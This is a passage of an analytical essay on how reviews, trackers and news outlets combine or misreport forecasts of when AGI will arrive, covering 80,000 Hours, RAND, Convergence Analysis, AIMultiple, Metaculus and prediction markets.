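This works for the airplane because missing a flight is a much smaller loss than dying. Suppose a precaution means losing 1 unit of value and would prevent a loss of 1,000. It is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, so it is worth taking whether the right figure is 5% or 44%. If the precaution means losing 200 units, it is worth taking only when the chance is above 20%. The superforecasters' figure and the Metaculus figure then lead to opposite decisions, so the weights matter a great deal. Some ways of preparing for AGI require little sacrifice, but others, such as changing career or halting research, can require a lot.

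The passenger can also assume that the experts understand airplanes. Todd starts from the premise that nobody has comparable expertise about AGI, so a warning from 30% of AI researchers is weaker evidence than one from 30% of aircraft engineers. The same ignorance makes it hard to be confident that AGI won't arrive soon, as Todd concludes. The analogy supports taking early AGI seriously, but it doesn't show whether 2029 or 2047 is the more likely date.

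### What changed in the 2026 version

In 2026, 80,000 Hours updated its paragraph on Metaculus. The earlier version reported over 1,000 responses, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031 as of December 2024. The revised version reports nearly 2,000 responses, with 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026, and adds that both dates had moved two years later in the past year.

The rest of the review stayed the same. Its summary table still lists Metaculus under 2027, so the page now gives two different 25% dates for the same forecasters. The table labels that figure "January 2025", so it is outdated but not false. The graph's caption has no such label and still describes a fall from 50 years away to five years away over four years, although a median of 2033 was about seven years away in February 2026.

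Correcting these details wouldn't overturn the claim that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, because three of the five dates would still be before 2030 with 2029 in the Metaculus row.

The first headline claim, that every group shortened its estimates in recent years, is harder to defend. It is still true of Metaculus if "recent years" goes back to 2020, but readers who see only the title, headline and table won't learn that Metaculus's estimate most recently lengthened. The claim was also too broad in 2025, because the XPT superforecasters stopped updating in October 2022. The review cites no earlier or later forecast from them, so it has no evidence that they shortened their estimates.

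Any single Metaculus figure soon goes out of date. A Metaculus listing from after mid-May 2026 had a median of November 2030, while a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project blog on 4 September gave the median as February 2033.

### Two objections from readers

When 80,000 Hours cited the Metaculus question in explaining its strategy, one reader objected strongly to treating it as evidence for AGI by 2030. Like Todd, the reader argued that a system could pass the four tests and still be unable to replace office workers. The reader added that none of the tests measures how quickly a system learns new tasks, which AI was bad at compared with exams. It is a large assumption, though perhaps a correct one, that any system that passed the tests would be only a year or two from real AGI.

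80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy. It said it had included the forecast mainly to show how far its own and other people's timelines had moved. It also said it knew of no closer match on a public forecasting site. Internally, it used a Google DeepMind definition, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It asked for better suggestions, and the reader had none.

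The reply is reasonable about the trend. If a question is too easy or too hard by roughly the same amount each year, its forecasts can still show which way opinion is moving. But a poor proxy matters much more in Todd's table, which lists the date itself, 2027, alongside dates for other definitions.

Another reader argued that the summary of expert views in *The case for AGI by 2030* was little more than Todd's own opinion, because he played down expert opinion when it went against his thesis and played it up when it agreed. The reader also asked why he quoted company leaders at the start of the article when he set aside the AI researchers for lacking skill at forecasting.

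The question about company leaders is fair, because Todd's own table lists them as having no forecasting expertise either. He also includes only the earlier of the researchers' two dates in the table. He mentions in the text that they gave just a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079, but he considers the forecast for all tasks more relevant to when AI might speed up research. He also criticizes the groups with early dates, saying that the leaders have been too optimistic and that the Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety probably give early dates partly because people interested in AI chose to take part. But he has no rule for how much to discount each group, so readers can't tell whether he would have treated the same weaknesses differently if the dates had been reversed.

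In October 2026, Todd compared the groups' expectations with the previous 18 months of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026 had also been too slow. These results give some support to his discounts, but he was judging his own earlier comparison, and 18 months of progress isn't enough to show which group is right about AGI.

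## Why do some reviews refuse to average the forecasts?

Todd didn't use a formula, but he still gave an overall verdict on AGI before 2030. Two other reviews compare many forecasts without combining them at all. One is from RAND, and the other is from Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI. Both are for planners, and their authors think these readers should consider several possible futures instead of relying on one date.

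### Convergence Analysis's 2024 investigation

*Timelines to Transformative AI* (Qureshi, 2024) collects notable forecasts of transformative AI or something close to it, mostly from the previous five years. Qureshi started with a list that colleagues helped to draw up and added to it while writing, without trying to be comprehensive. The collection is much more varied than Epoch AI's ten forecasts and includes six expert surveys, Metaculus, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, two surveys of the general public, two models and 13 individuals. In one of the public surveys, of 1,099 Americans, the median forecast for AGI was 2025, two years away. The economist Robin Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

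The two models were Cotra's and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which came out three months after Epoch AI's literature review. The Direct Approach estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system whose scientific papers nobody could tell from a human scientist's. It relies on a hypothetical judge who reads a text piece by piece to decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. The better the imitation, the more text the judge needs. If the judge needs more text than a typical paper contains, the machine can write papers as well as scientists do.

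Epoch AI calculated how much computation this would take from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a system's performance and the computation used to train it. It also allowed for human judges being less perceptive than a perfect judge. As in Cotra's model, it then projected when developers could afford that much computation. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033. Epoch AI regards its computation figure as an upper bound, because AI might do science without imitating people so exactly. But the same scaling laws wrongly implied that a perfect judge could identify existing language models after a few words, so extrapolating them to much larger models is very uncertain.

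Qureshi put all the forecasts in one table but warned readers not to compare the dates directly. The forecasters used different definitions, chose different years and probability levels, and didn't always make clear whether they meant a system's development or its widespread use. Some gave no probabilities. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, two AI researchers sceptical of early dates, gave no dates. Mitchell argues that people mistake success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence, and that things people find easy, such as playing charades, may be the hardest for machines. A pooling formula can't include an argument without a date, so pooling tends to leave out sceptics who won't give one.

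The review's main finding is that most recent median dates were 10 to 40 years away, between 2034 and 2064. This range is rough. Metaculus's 2031 and the Direct Approach's 2033 fall slightly before it, and the company leaders' dates fall well before it.

The forum that hosted the review posted an automatically generated summary below it that misstates this finding and makes the forecasts seem later than they are. The summary gives a 10–50% chance of transformative AI within 10 to 40 years as the general estimate, but a median date within 40 years means that the chance of arrival within 40 years is at least 50%. The lower figures probably come from another passage, where Qureshi reports that many AI safety specialists see a 10–50% chance within 15 years and a better than even chance within 40.

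One reader found it odd to see Hanson listed beside leading AI researchers, but agreed that his arguments deserved a hearing. The reader added that the personal forecasts came disproportionately from effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities whose members are much more likely than sceptics to put numbers on their views. Qureshi replied that the first list of well-known people had leaned heavily towards early dates, so he had looked for sceptics, and Hanson was one of the few with rough numbers. Qureshi also said the sources didn't all deserve equal weight, and that later work might make this clearer.

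The reply justifies including Hanson. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about weight, because the main finding is a count of forecasts, which weights them equally. Qureshi set aside a few, including the AI Impacts dates for full automation of labor, but gave no weights for the rest.

Qureshi concluded that nobody should rely much on any one date or distribution, and that timelines could be short enough to deserve serious preparation. This fits Convergence Analysis's wider plan, described in *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, to analyse which scenarios are most likely and which strategies would work best across them. Qureshi's follow-up, *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, sets out seven scenarios of rapid progress and argues that transformative AI by 2035 is plausible.

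### RAND's five kinds of evidence

Sarma and colleagues wrote their 2026 report mainly for American policymakers. They divide the evidence into five kinds and discuss the strengths and limits of each.

| Evidence | Finding in early 2026 | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | 2047 for HLMI | Respondents know the technology; large samples show the range of opinion | Wording changes the answers; optimists may be overrepresented; no record on AGI |
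| Forecasting sites and markets | About 2033 on Metaculus | React quickly to news; good record on short-term questions | Need narrow definitions; long questions tie up traders' money; wealthy traders could move small markets |
| Models based on computation | About 2030 to 2033 in recent versions | State their assumptions, so others can dispute them | Some inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude; no systematic independent replication |
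| Extrapolated trends | AI could do week-long projects by the late 2020s, or as early as late 2026 | Use measured data; separate trends can be checked against each other | Cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus; test scores may not measure general ability |
| Company investment | Over $300 billion a year | Companies are risking their own money | The same companies make the earliest forecasts; they may spend for fear of a rival |

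Only the first three kinds give dates for AGI. Investment of $300 billion a year is far more than the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s boom received, which was about $500 million over a decade for a knowledge base called Cyc. But the investment figure doesn't correspond to any particular date, so a pooled estimate would have to leave it out or rely on somebody's guess about what date it implies.

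Sarma and colleagues suggest that the narrow definitions on forecasting sites probably make the forecast dates too early, because a narrow target is easier to reach. This argument is only partly convincing for Metaculus, because its robotics test pushes the date later.

RAND also rates how robust various signals are, meaning how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it predicts a date. Growth in computation, growth in investment and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates all get a "high" rating. The continuation of scaling laws gets "medium". Forecasts of economic effects get "low", as do specific dates, which are the numbers a pooling formula would combine.

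As further support, Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent European policy assessment" that places AGI between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. RAND (2025) published that assessment jointly with the Centre for Future Generations. It has different authors, but RAND also published the report by Sarma and colleagues, who describe the assessment as reviewing the same evidence.

### Three stages of arrival

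Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that people might mean by the arrival of AGI:

- capability, when a system with the required abilities first exists, probably inside the company that built it;
- deployment, when widely used products or workflows include those abilities;
- societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

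Transformation could come long after capability. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory. Very capable AI might also speed up its own deployment. So nobody can convert a capability date into a transformation date by adding a standard number of years.

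Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach some level of capability, while economists usually forecast when it will have transformative effects. Averaging a 2030 date for the first with a 2045 date for the second would give mid-2037, which isn't anyone's forecast of either event.

The stages also matter for policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, so RAND advises basing security measures on capability. Governments can base help for displaced workers on observed job losses, provided they have already built the programmes to deliver it. Support for research and infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and restarting is expensive.

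### Sorting views by their assumptions

Sarma and colleagues sort experts into three archetypes based on how the experts think AI will progress, rather than averaging dates. They split one archetype into a nearer and a more sceptical end, which gives four positions.

| Position | Expectation | Date | RAND's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Larger versions of current systems will be enough, and AI will speed up AI research | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid change |
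| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Deep learning needs some new architectures | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning will reach fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Focus on governing narrow AI, avoid overpreparing and fund varied approaches |
| Economic skeptic | AI may improve quickly, but the economy will change slowly | 2040s or later, for economic transformation | Distinguish capability from impact and let labor policy react to events |

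These positions differ on whether current methods are sufficient for AGI, how quickly AGI would spread through the economy, and how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. A planner who knows which of these is in dispute knows what evidence to look for. On current methods, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train do well on truly unfamiliar problems, not just on benchmarks. On the speed of improvement, the most direct evidence would be the share of AI research done by AI, but AI companies hold most of that data.

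A person can fit more than one archetype. Someone can be both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic, since one view is about technology and the other about its effects. The archetypes' dates also overlap. Sarma and colleagues describe LeCun as a leading paradigm shift advocate, but in October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer. His estimate is not far from some scaling maximalists' dates, although he rejects their reasoning.

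RAND advises planners to test each policy against all the positions rather than choosing one, and to give priority to investments that would be useful in any of them, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. If a policy makes sense only on a short or a long timeline, planners should state that assumption and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. For example, Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise any policy that assumes a long timeline if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

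Sarma and colleagues compare preparing for AGI to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The researchers acknowledge that AGI differs in one important way. If the earliest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time.

### A review drafted by language models

Sarma and colleagues state that their report is not a systematic review, so they did not search for and select sources by a fixed procedure. Most of the literature is on blogs, forums and forecasting sites instead of in indexed journals. They used their knowledge of the field to find the main works, then looked for more sources from there.

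Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the text between October and December 2025, using outlines and ideas from the lead researcher. People then checked and revised the drafts over dozens of exchanges with the models. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, papers that didn't exist, outdated facts and passages that confused different concepts. Near the end, each of the four authors separately checked every reference, partly with language models. They take responsibility for any remaining errors and are confident that none affects the conclusions.

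Several errors remained, including inconsistent definitions of HLMI. The report's summary uses roughly AI Impacts' definition, but two later chapters use the less demanding one from Müller and Bostrom's older survey.

The mix-up makes the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor look less strange than it is. It also affects Sarma and colleagues' claim that matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks is a higher bar than HLMI. That is true of the older definition of HLMI, but AI Impacts' version includes physical tasks, so AI could match the best professionals at cognitive tasks before it reaches HLMI.

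The RAND report describes the change in Metaculus's forecast in three ways. In a footnote to the summary, the forecast moves "from 50 years to five years from 2025", which suggests a date of 2030. In the methods chapter, it moves from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and in the appendix, from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten by 2025. All three can be true if they refer to different months. AEI (2025), an American think tank, reported that the Metaculus date moved from March 2030 in February 2025 to November 2032 by late April. But the RAND report doesn't make clear whether its three descriptions refer to different months, and the footnote also combines Metaculus's "weak" and "strong" AGI questions, which have different dates.

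Some errors in the report make the forecasts look more alike than they are:

- The appendix describes a "consistent shift" in expert surveys towards earlier dates, but the dates it lists are midcentury, 2061 and 2047, so the first change was towards a later one.
- The appendix gives Davidson's semi-informative priors central estimates from the 2030s to the middle of the century. His central estimate was only about an 8% chance by 2036, and Epoch AI lists the model at 20% by 2100.
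- A later chapter claims that optimistic and pessimistic forecasts have converged, without citing any source. Elsewhere, Sarma and colleagues describe a range from months to decades.

They also repeat Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts and non-experts, ten years after Grace showed that it rested on an error.

Most of these errors are wrong descriptions of real works, which are harder to catch than citations of nonexistent papers. Using language models didn't necessarily cause them, since Todd's review and Armstrong and Sotala's paper contain errors too.

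The advice to prepare for several timelines still holds because it doesn't depend on any particular date. The claim that forecasts moved earlier also holds for its most important comparisons, Metaculus since 2020 and the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. The claim that different methods are converging is much weaker. Davidson's model is one of the clearest exceptions, and the report gives the wrong dates for that model. It's safer to check the original source before quoting a figure from the report.

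### When is an average misleading?

Different definitions are the most obvious reason not to average, but an average can also mislead when everyone is forecasting the same event. In a LessWrong dialogue also titled *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, all forecast when AI could automate 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were four, 13 and 40 years away, which average to 19. A government that planned for that average would be about 15 years late if Kokotajlo was right and about two decades early if Erdil was.

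This is a good argument against averaging dates, but a weaker one against pooling whole distributions, as Epoch AI did. A pooled curve would still show a substantial chance of both early and late arrival, but it would lose information about where the uncertainty comes from, which the archetypes keep. If one forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if both were unsure and gave it 50%. In the first case, finding out why they disagree is worthwhile, because one of them may know something the other doesn't or may have made a mistake.

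Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers can't work out what to do from a probability alone. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening, for example, is of limited use in judging whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment. The answers would be more useful, but they would still be numerical forecasts.

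The main drawback of refusing to combine forecasts is that readers don't learn how much to spend on each possibility. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that excessive precaution takes money from present problems, and that fear of a catastrophe can be used to justify almost any expense. They favour actions that help in every scenario, but this, like Todd's airplane analogy, doesn't settle whether to adopt an expensive measure, such as strict safety rules that would be wasted if AGI were 30 years away. Beliefs about timing clearly affect decisions. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

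A review without probabilities also can't be scored. RAND's list includes both scaling maximalists, who will have been right if AGI arrives in 2029, and sceptical paradigm shift advocates, who will have been right if it arrives in 2055. It gives no indication of which is more likely. Epoch AI's pooled judgments, by contrast, gave a 25% chance by 2030, which people can compare with the outcome and with other forecasts.

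Sarma and colleagues aren't opposed to scoring or weighting forecasts in principle, but they think there is currently no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers or superforecasters deserve more weight. They want to get that evidence from tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who compared forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt did best, while superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most.

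Such tournaments might not change the average much. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks in its 2022 tournament. If the same is true of AGI dates, giving more weight to accurate forecasters would leave the combined date roughly the same. The records would still help identify people who are consistently wrong.

Planners who need a number can also get one from the archetypes, by assigning probabilities to them. Suppose a planner gives the scaling maximalists a 30% chance of being right, the nearer paradigm shift advocates 50% and the sceptical ones 20%. Suppose also that the chance of AGI by 2035 would be 80%, 20% and 2% under the three views. (The economic skeptics are left out because their date is for a later stage.) The overall chance is

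0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 34%

A second planner who accepts the same three conditional figures but weights the positions at 10%, 50% and 40% gets 19%. These figures are invented, and the formula is the same weighted average that Epoch AI used for its models. But the two planners can see that they disagree only about whether current methods are enough for AGI, so they know which evidence could bring them to agree.

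## How do continuously updated trackers combine forecasts?

Some trackers recombine forecasts as new figures come in. The AGI Timelines Dashboard, from Goodheart Labs, takes its figures from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on future events. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, has updated a web page of AGI predictions since 2017, adding surveys and remarks by well-known people to the market forecasts. Both reduce many forecasts to one date or a short range, although the forecasts aren't all about the same event.

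### One date from several questions

*Timeline* (2026), a web page that lists AGI predictions, reports that on 23 May 2026 the dashboard gave 2031 as the date of AGI, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2043. According to the page, the range describes current opinion better than any single date, but the dashboard has no single clean definition of AGI because it combines Metaculus-style questions about AGI with markets about a Turing test.

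*Timeline* doesn't give the dashboard's formula, but a simple average of four similar forecasts shows the difficulty. Dilmegani, in *AGI/Singularity*, the current version of AIMultiple's page, lists these dates as of August 2026:

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Metaculus: first "weakly general" AI system | 2028 |
| Metaculus: AI passes a long, adversarial Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | 2033 |
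| Manifold: AI can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test | 2034 |

The forecasts for the four questions average 2031, the same as the dashboard's figure in May, though that may be a coincidence. None of the four forecasts is 2031. The average is three years later than the forecast for the weakly general system and two years earlier than the forecast for the general one.

A tracker could instead average the probabilities for each year, as Epoch AI did with its models. If the four probabilities average 50% for some year, the expected number of these events to have happened by then is two. That is a reasonable measure of progress, but it doesn't mean there is a 50% chance of AGI by that year.

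The width of the range is hard to interpret for the same reason. Even if the forecasters on each question were certain of their date, the combined curve would climb in steps from 2028 to 2034, showing six years of uncertainty that no forecaster had. Part of the 16-year range from 2027 to 2043 may likewise come from differences between the questions.

A combined date can move later even when AI progresses faster than expected. If an AI system passed the weakly general tests in 2027, a year ahead of the forecast, that question would close. A tracker that then dropped it would average the remaining forecasts of 2029, 2033 and 2034, and its combined date would move from 2031 to 2032. In practice, the other three forecasts would probably move earlier in response, and a tracker could avoid the problem by keeping the closed question in the average.

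### What the Manifold and Kalshi figures measure

Manifold's *AGI When?* market is meant to find the community's median forecast, according to its description, but the page displays the expected year, which is a mean. One trader noticed that the page showed 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. Averaging the expected year with Metaculus medians therefore mixes a mean with medians, as well as forecasts of different kinds of events.

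The average also depends on the last year in the market's list. Traders treat 2049 as "2049 or later", so a person who expects such a machine in 2100 has to bet on 2049. Without this cutoff, the displayed year would be later.

One copy of the market's page shows an expected year of 2046 and another shows 2036, both with about 1,100 traders. The later year is hard to believe. If traders had split all the probability between just two years, 2030 and 2049, they would have needed to put 84% on 2049 to produce it. It could be a brief swing in prices or a display fault. Either way, a tracker that copied it automatically would have moved the four-question average from 2031 to 2034.

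In August 2026, traders in the Kalshi market on Dilmegani's page gave OpenAI a 45% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. AGI from Google or Anthropic would not settle the market, so its forecast should be later than one for AGI from any developer. But a company has some freedom to decide what it calls AGI, which could make the forecast earlier.

### Keeping the questions apart

In 2025, a forecasting blogger tried to find every question about AGI timelines on Metaculus and the prediction markets, and reported each one separately, with its criteria. An average would have hidden the difference between forecasts that AGI would arrive and forecasts that a company would announce it. Manifold gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving that year, while Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI a 24% and 27% chance, respectively, of announcing that it had achieved AGI.

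An announcement of AGI could be more likely than AGI itself only if OpenAI might announce it before it existed. The blogger's explanation was that the company might do so as marketing. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also reportedly defined AGI by profits of $100 billion, which has little to do with the usual definitions. The three figures average about 22%, but that average is not the chance of either AGI or an announcement.

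The blogger also compared what the questions required. Metaculus forecast the general system for about mid-2030, while Manifold's separate yearly markets gave a 47% chance before 2028 of AGI, defined as the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can. The blogger thought this definition was closer to the real meaning of AGI than the Metaculus tests, although it leaves more to the judgment of whoever settles the market. When the forecasts are shown separately, readers can prefer Metaculus if they care about robots or Manifold if they care about office work, but a combined line doesn't let them choose.

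Unlike a dashboard, a written survey usually goes out of date. This survey partly solved the problem by embedding the live markets beside the text, so readers could see new figures without anyone averaging them.

### What AIMultiple counts as a prediction

AIMultiple's page collects many more forecasts. Dilmegani counted 8,590 predictions in the May 2025 version, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*. He now writes the page with Sıla Ermut, and by 9 November 2026 its title referred to 10,000 predictions.

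The total has three parts: more than 6,000 participants in 11 surveys, 3,900 predictions from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus, and 18 individuals. These add up to a little over 9,900. So nearly every "prediction" is one person who took part in a survey or on a forecasting site. The charts and tables use far fewer numbers, and the downloadable data behind them consist of 274 points.

The forecasting sites probably had fewer than 3,900 different participants. The three Metaculus questions in the table above had about 1,800, 180 and 1,900 participants, which add up to almost 3,900 (3,880) without any of the 1,100 traders on Manifold. Anyone who answered both the weakly general question and the general one counts twice, and many people probably did, since the two questions are closely related and on the same site.

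Not everyone in the survey total is an AI researcher either, although the page describes the participants as "AI researchers and experts". In early 2025, the page covered 10 surveys with 5,288 participants. The eleventh is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the only more recent one with an AGI date that the page describes. It surveyed 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. Adding only the experts and superforecasters gives 5,545, so the total passes 6,000 only if the members of the public are counted too.

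AIMultiple's participant count also includes people who did not forecast AGI. It counts 2,778 people from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but that survey collected only 1,714 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the event whose 2047 date the page reports.

### A weighted average for each year

The page's chart divides the predictions into three categories: individuals, scientific surveys and prediction markets. For each category, AIMultiple plots a weighted average of the predictions made in a given year as the expected date of AGI. It doesn't state the weights. Weighting by number of participants would be natural, given how the page counts predictions. The three Metaculus forecasts for August 2026 average about mid-2030 with those weights and 2030 with equal weights, so the choice makes little difference there.

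The larger difficulty is that predictions from different years come from different people and often concern different events. A reader named Ellis asked why scientists in 2012 expected AGI in 2045 while those in 2018 expected it in 2068. Ermut answered that researchers had probably seen AI succeed at narrow tasks without becoming general and realized how hard the problem was.

Researchers may have changed their minds between 2012 and 2018, but the chart can't show it. The 2012 figure matches the survey by Müller and Bostrom, whose experts put the even-odds date between 2040 and 2050. The 2018 figure matches the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which half of the 165 experts gave a date before 2068. The later survey asked about AI that could do 99% of paid tasks, while the earlier one asked about most human professions. The harder target and the new group of respondents could explain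 the whole 23-year difference between the figures.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) largely avoids this problem by following the same forecasters over time. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, plots 15 forecasts separately, each with a range, at up to four points between 2023 and April 2026. Most come from individuals, and one is the Metaculus community's. Each person it follows has published at least two precise forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, or of roughly the same event.

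FutureSearch admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. But if a forecaster keeps using the same slightly different definition, a change in their date still reflects a change of opinion. The method leaves out people who have never given numbers or have given them only once, so its chart describes a small group of committed forecasters rather than experts in general.

### Does a larger group deserve more weight?

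More predictions make the answer more reliable, as AIMultiple's emphasis on their number suggests, but only by reducing random error. With 100 times as many respondents, random error is about a tenth as large, but errors that the respondents share and the effect of the question's wording don't shrink. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, asking for years instead of probabilities changed the date by 17 years, and asking another 100,000 people the same two questions would probably leave most of that gap.

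Epoch AI weighted the judgment-based forecasts by trust, giving 40% to Samotsvety's eight members and 8% to the 738 respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Weighting by the number of people would have given the survey 69% and Samotsvety less than 1%, lowering the pooled chance of AGI by 2050 from 57% to about 47%.

The 2026 survey shows how weighting forecasts by the number of people in each group can favour the wrong group. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives the median date for AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks as 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The public made up 70% of the participants, so weighting the three medians by group size gives almost 2035, about five years later than the experts' date. According to Todd, the public was also one of the two groups that had underestimated recent AI progress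 the most.

A group's size isn't a good substitute for evidence about how well its members forecast. Small groups aren't necessarily more accurate, and Epoch AI's trust in Samotsvety could prove mistaken.

### The headline and the surveys

Near the top of the page, Dilmegani forecasts that AGI will arrive "Between late 2020s and early 2030s". Further down, he reports that most surveys put a 50% chance of AGI between 2047 and 2061. More than 6,000 of the 10,000 predictions mentioned in the title come from those surveys, so the date near the top doesn't represent most of the predictions.

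It fits the other two categories much better. The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts run from 2028 to 2034, and many of the company leaders on the page give dates before 2030. In his conclusion, Dilmegani attributes the early dates especially to entrepreneurs, and he notes elsewhere that they benefit from interest in AI.

The age of the surveys does not fully justify the headline. Most of them are old, and the 2047 date comes from 2023, while the markets respond to each new system. But the newest survey on the page, by the Forecasting Research Institute, is from spring 2026, and its experts' median is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A summary that included it would have to extend to the middle of the century.

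Those 2026 dates are also conditional on AGI arriving at some point, which makes them earlier than ordinary medians. The survey's superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that it would. Someone with that estimate reaches an overall chance of 50% only when the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which happens between 2050 and 2065 on the experts' curve.

AIMultiple's other headline claim, that most AI experts consider AGI inevitable, is also too strong. In a 2019 survey on the page, 21% of participants thought the singularity would never happen. The other 79% expected it to happen, but that doesn't mean they considered it inevitable.

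### Errors in individual entries

According to Dilmegani's AIMultiple page, Samotsvety updated its forecast in January 2026, with eight forecasters giving a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. Yagudin and colleagues published the same average dates, from eight forecasters, on 24 January 2023. The page's footnote cites their post, so the page dates the forecast three years too late.

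The mistake matters most for the 10% date. In January 2023, a 10% chance by 2026 allowed for at least three years of further progress. Dated January 2026 and reworded as a chance "in 2026", the same forecast covers only the next twelve months. The wrong date also makes it seem that Yagudin and colleagues still expected AGI in 2041 after seeing three years of AI progress that had not yet happened when they made their forecast.

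Other entries change what the person or market was forecasting:

- AIMultiple uses "singularity" as another name for AGI and lists Ray Kurzweil under 2045. *Timeline* separates his two predictions, an AI that passes the Turing test in 2029 and a singularity, in which human and artificial intelligence merge, in 2045. The first is much closer to the usual meaning of AGI, so the entry is about 16 years too late.
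- The page attributes a 2040 date to Cotra's analysis of growth in training computation, but that date was her later personal forecast, not her model's.
- The page gives Polymarket's forecast as a 9% chance that OpenAI "achieves AGI" by 2027. The title of the market, which appears in the page's own references, asks whether OpenAI will *announce* it. The difference could matter, since the page also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have a system he would call AGI inside the company by the end of 2026.

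A fourth entry, which lists Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, under 2040, may be based on a joke. In 2021, a reader pointed out that Winston had been making fun of such predictions. Winston had said that people had been saying "20 years" for the past 50 years, and that he was happy to say it too because it would be true eventually. Dilmegani agreed that he should have read the source more carefully and tried to explain Winston's point better. The page now mentions that Winston found the date hard to estimate, but still lists him under 2040.

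Correcting these entries would probably not change the headline range, since no single entry determines it. But the errors show that frequent updates to a page don't guarantee that every entry has been checked recently. AIMultiple's changelog lists 32 updates, and in early December 2026 the date at the top was less than a month old, but readers can't tell from either when anyone last checked a particular entry. *Timeline* has a useful rule against one form of this problem: it treats new AI models as evidence about timelines, but changes a listed date only when the source's own forecast changes. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind narrowed his estimate, *Timeline* added a new row and kept the old one.

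### From a web page to "scientists suggest"

Early in 2025, Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* described AIMultiple's page as a new analysis of "thousands of expert opinions", with about 8,600 predictions from "scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs". Only 5,288 of these came from the surveys. The page lists few individuals, so nearly all of the remaining 3,300 or so (38%) must have come from forecasting sites, where participants don't have to be experts.

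Live Science also reported that the 2023 AI Impacts survey suggested AGI by 2040 "at the latest". But the survey's median date for HLMI was 2047, which leaves a 50% chance that HLMI arrives later or never. AIMultiple may have contributed to this mistake, because in May 2025 its page summarized current surveys as predicting AGI around 2040, although it didn't present that as the latest possible date.

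In January 2026, a Popular Mechanics article was headlined *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026). A repost from September 2025, *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025), appears to be an earlier version of the same article. The repost attributes the six-month figure to one person, the chief executive of Anthropic, and places him at the far end of the range of predictions. It also reports that most respondents expected AGI within the next half-century.

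The "scientists" in the headline were therefore one company leader. Readers who saw both versions might also have thought that the forecast had become shorter, when the predicted date was the same but closer. In Media Street's repost, the article's introduction describes AIMultiple's work as a "macro analysis of surveys over the past 15 years", which leaves out the forecasting sites and the individuals. The six-month prediction did not come from a survey.

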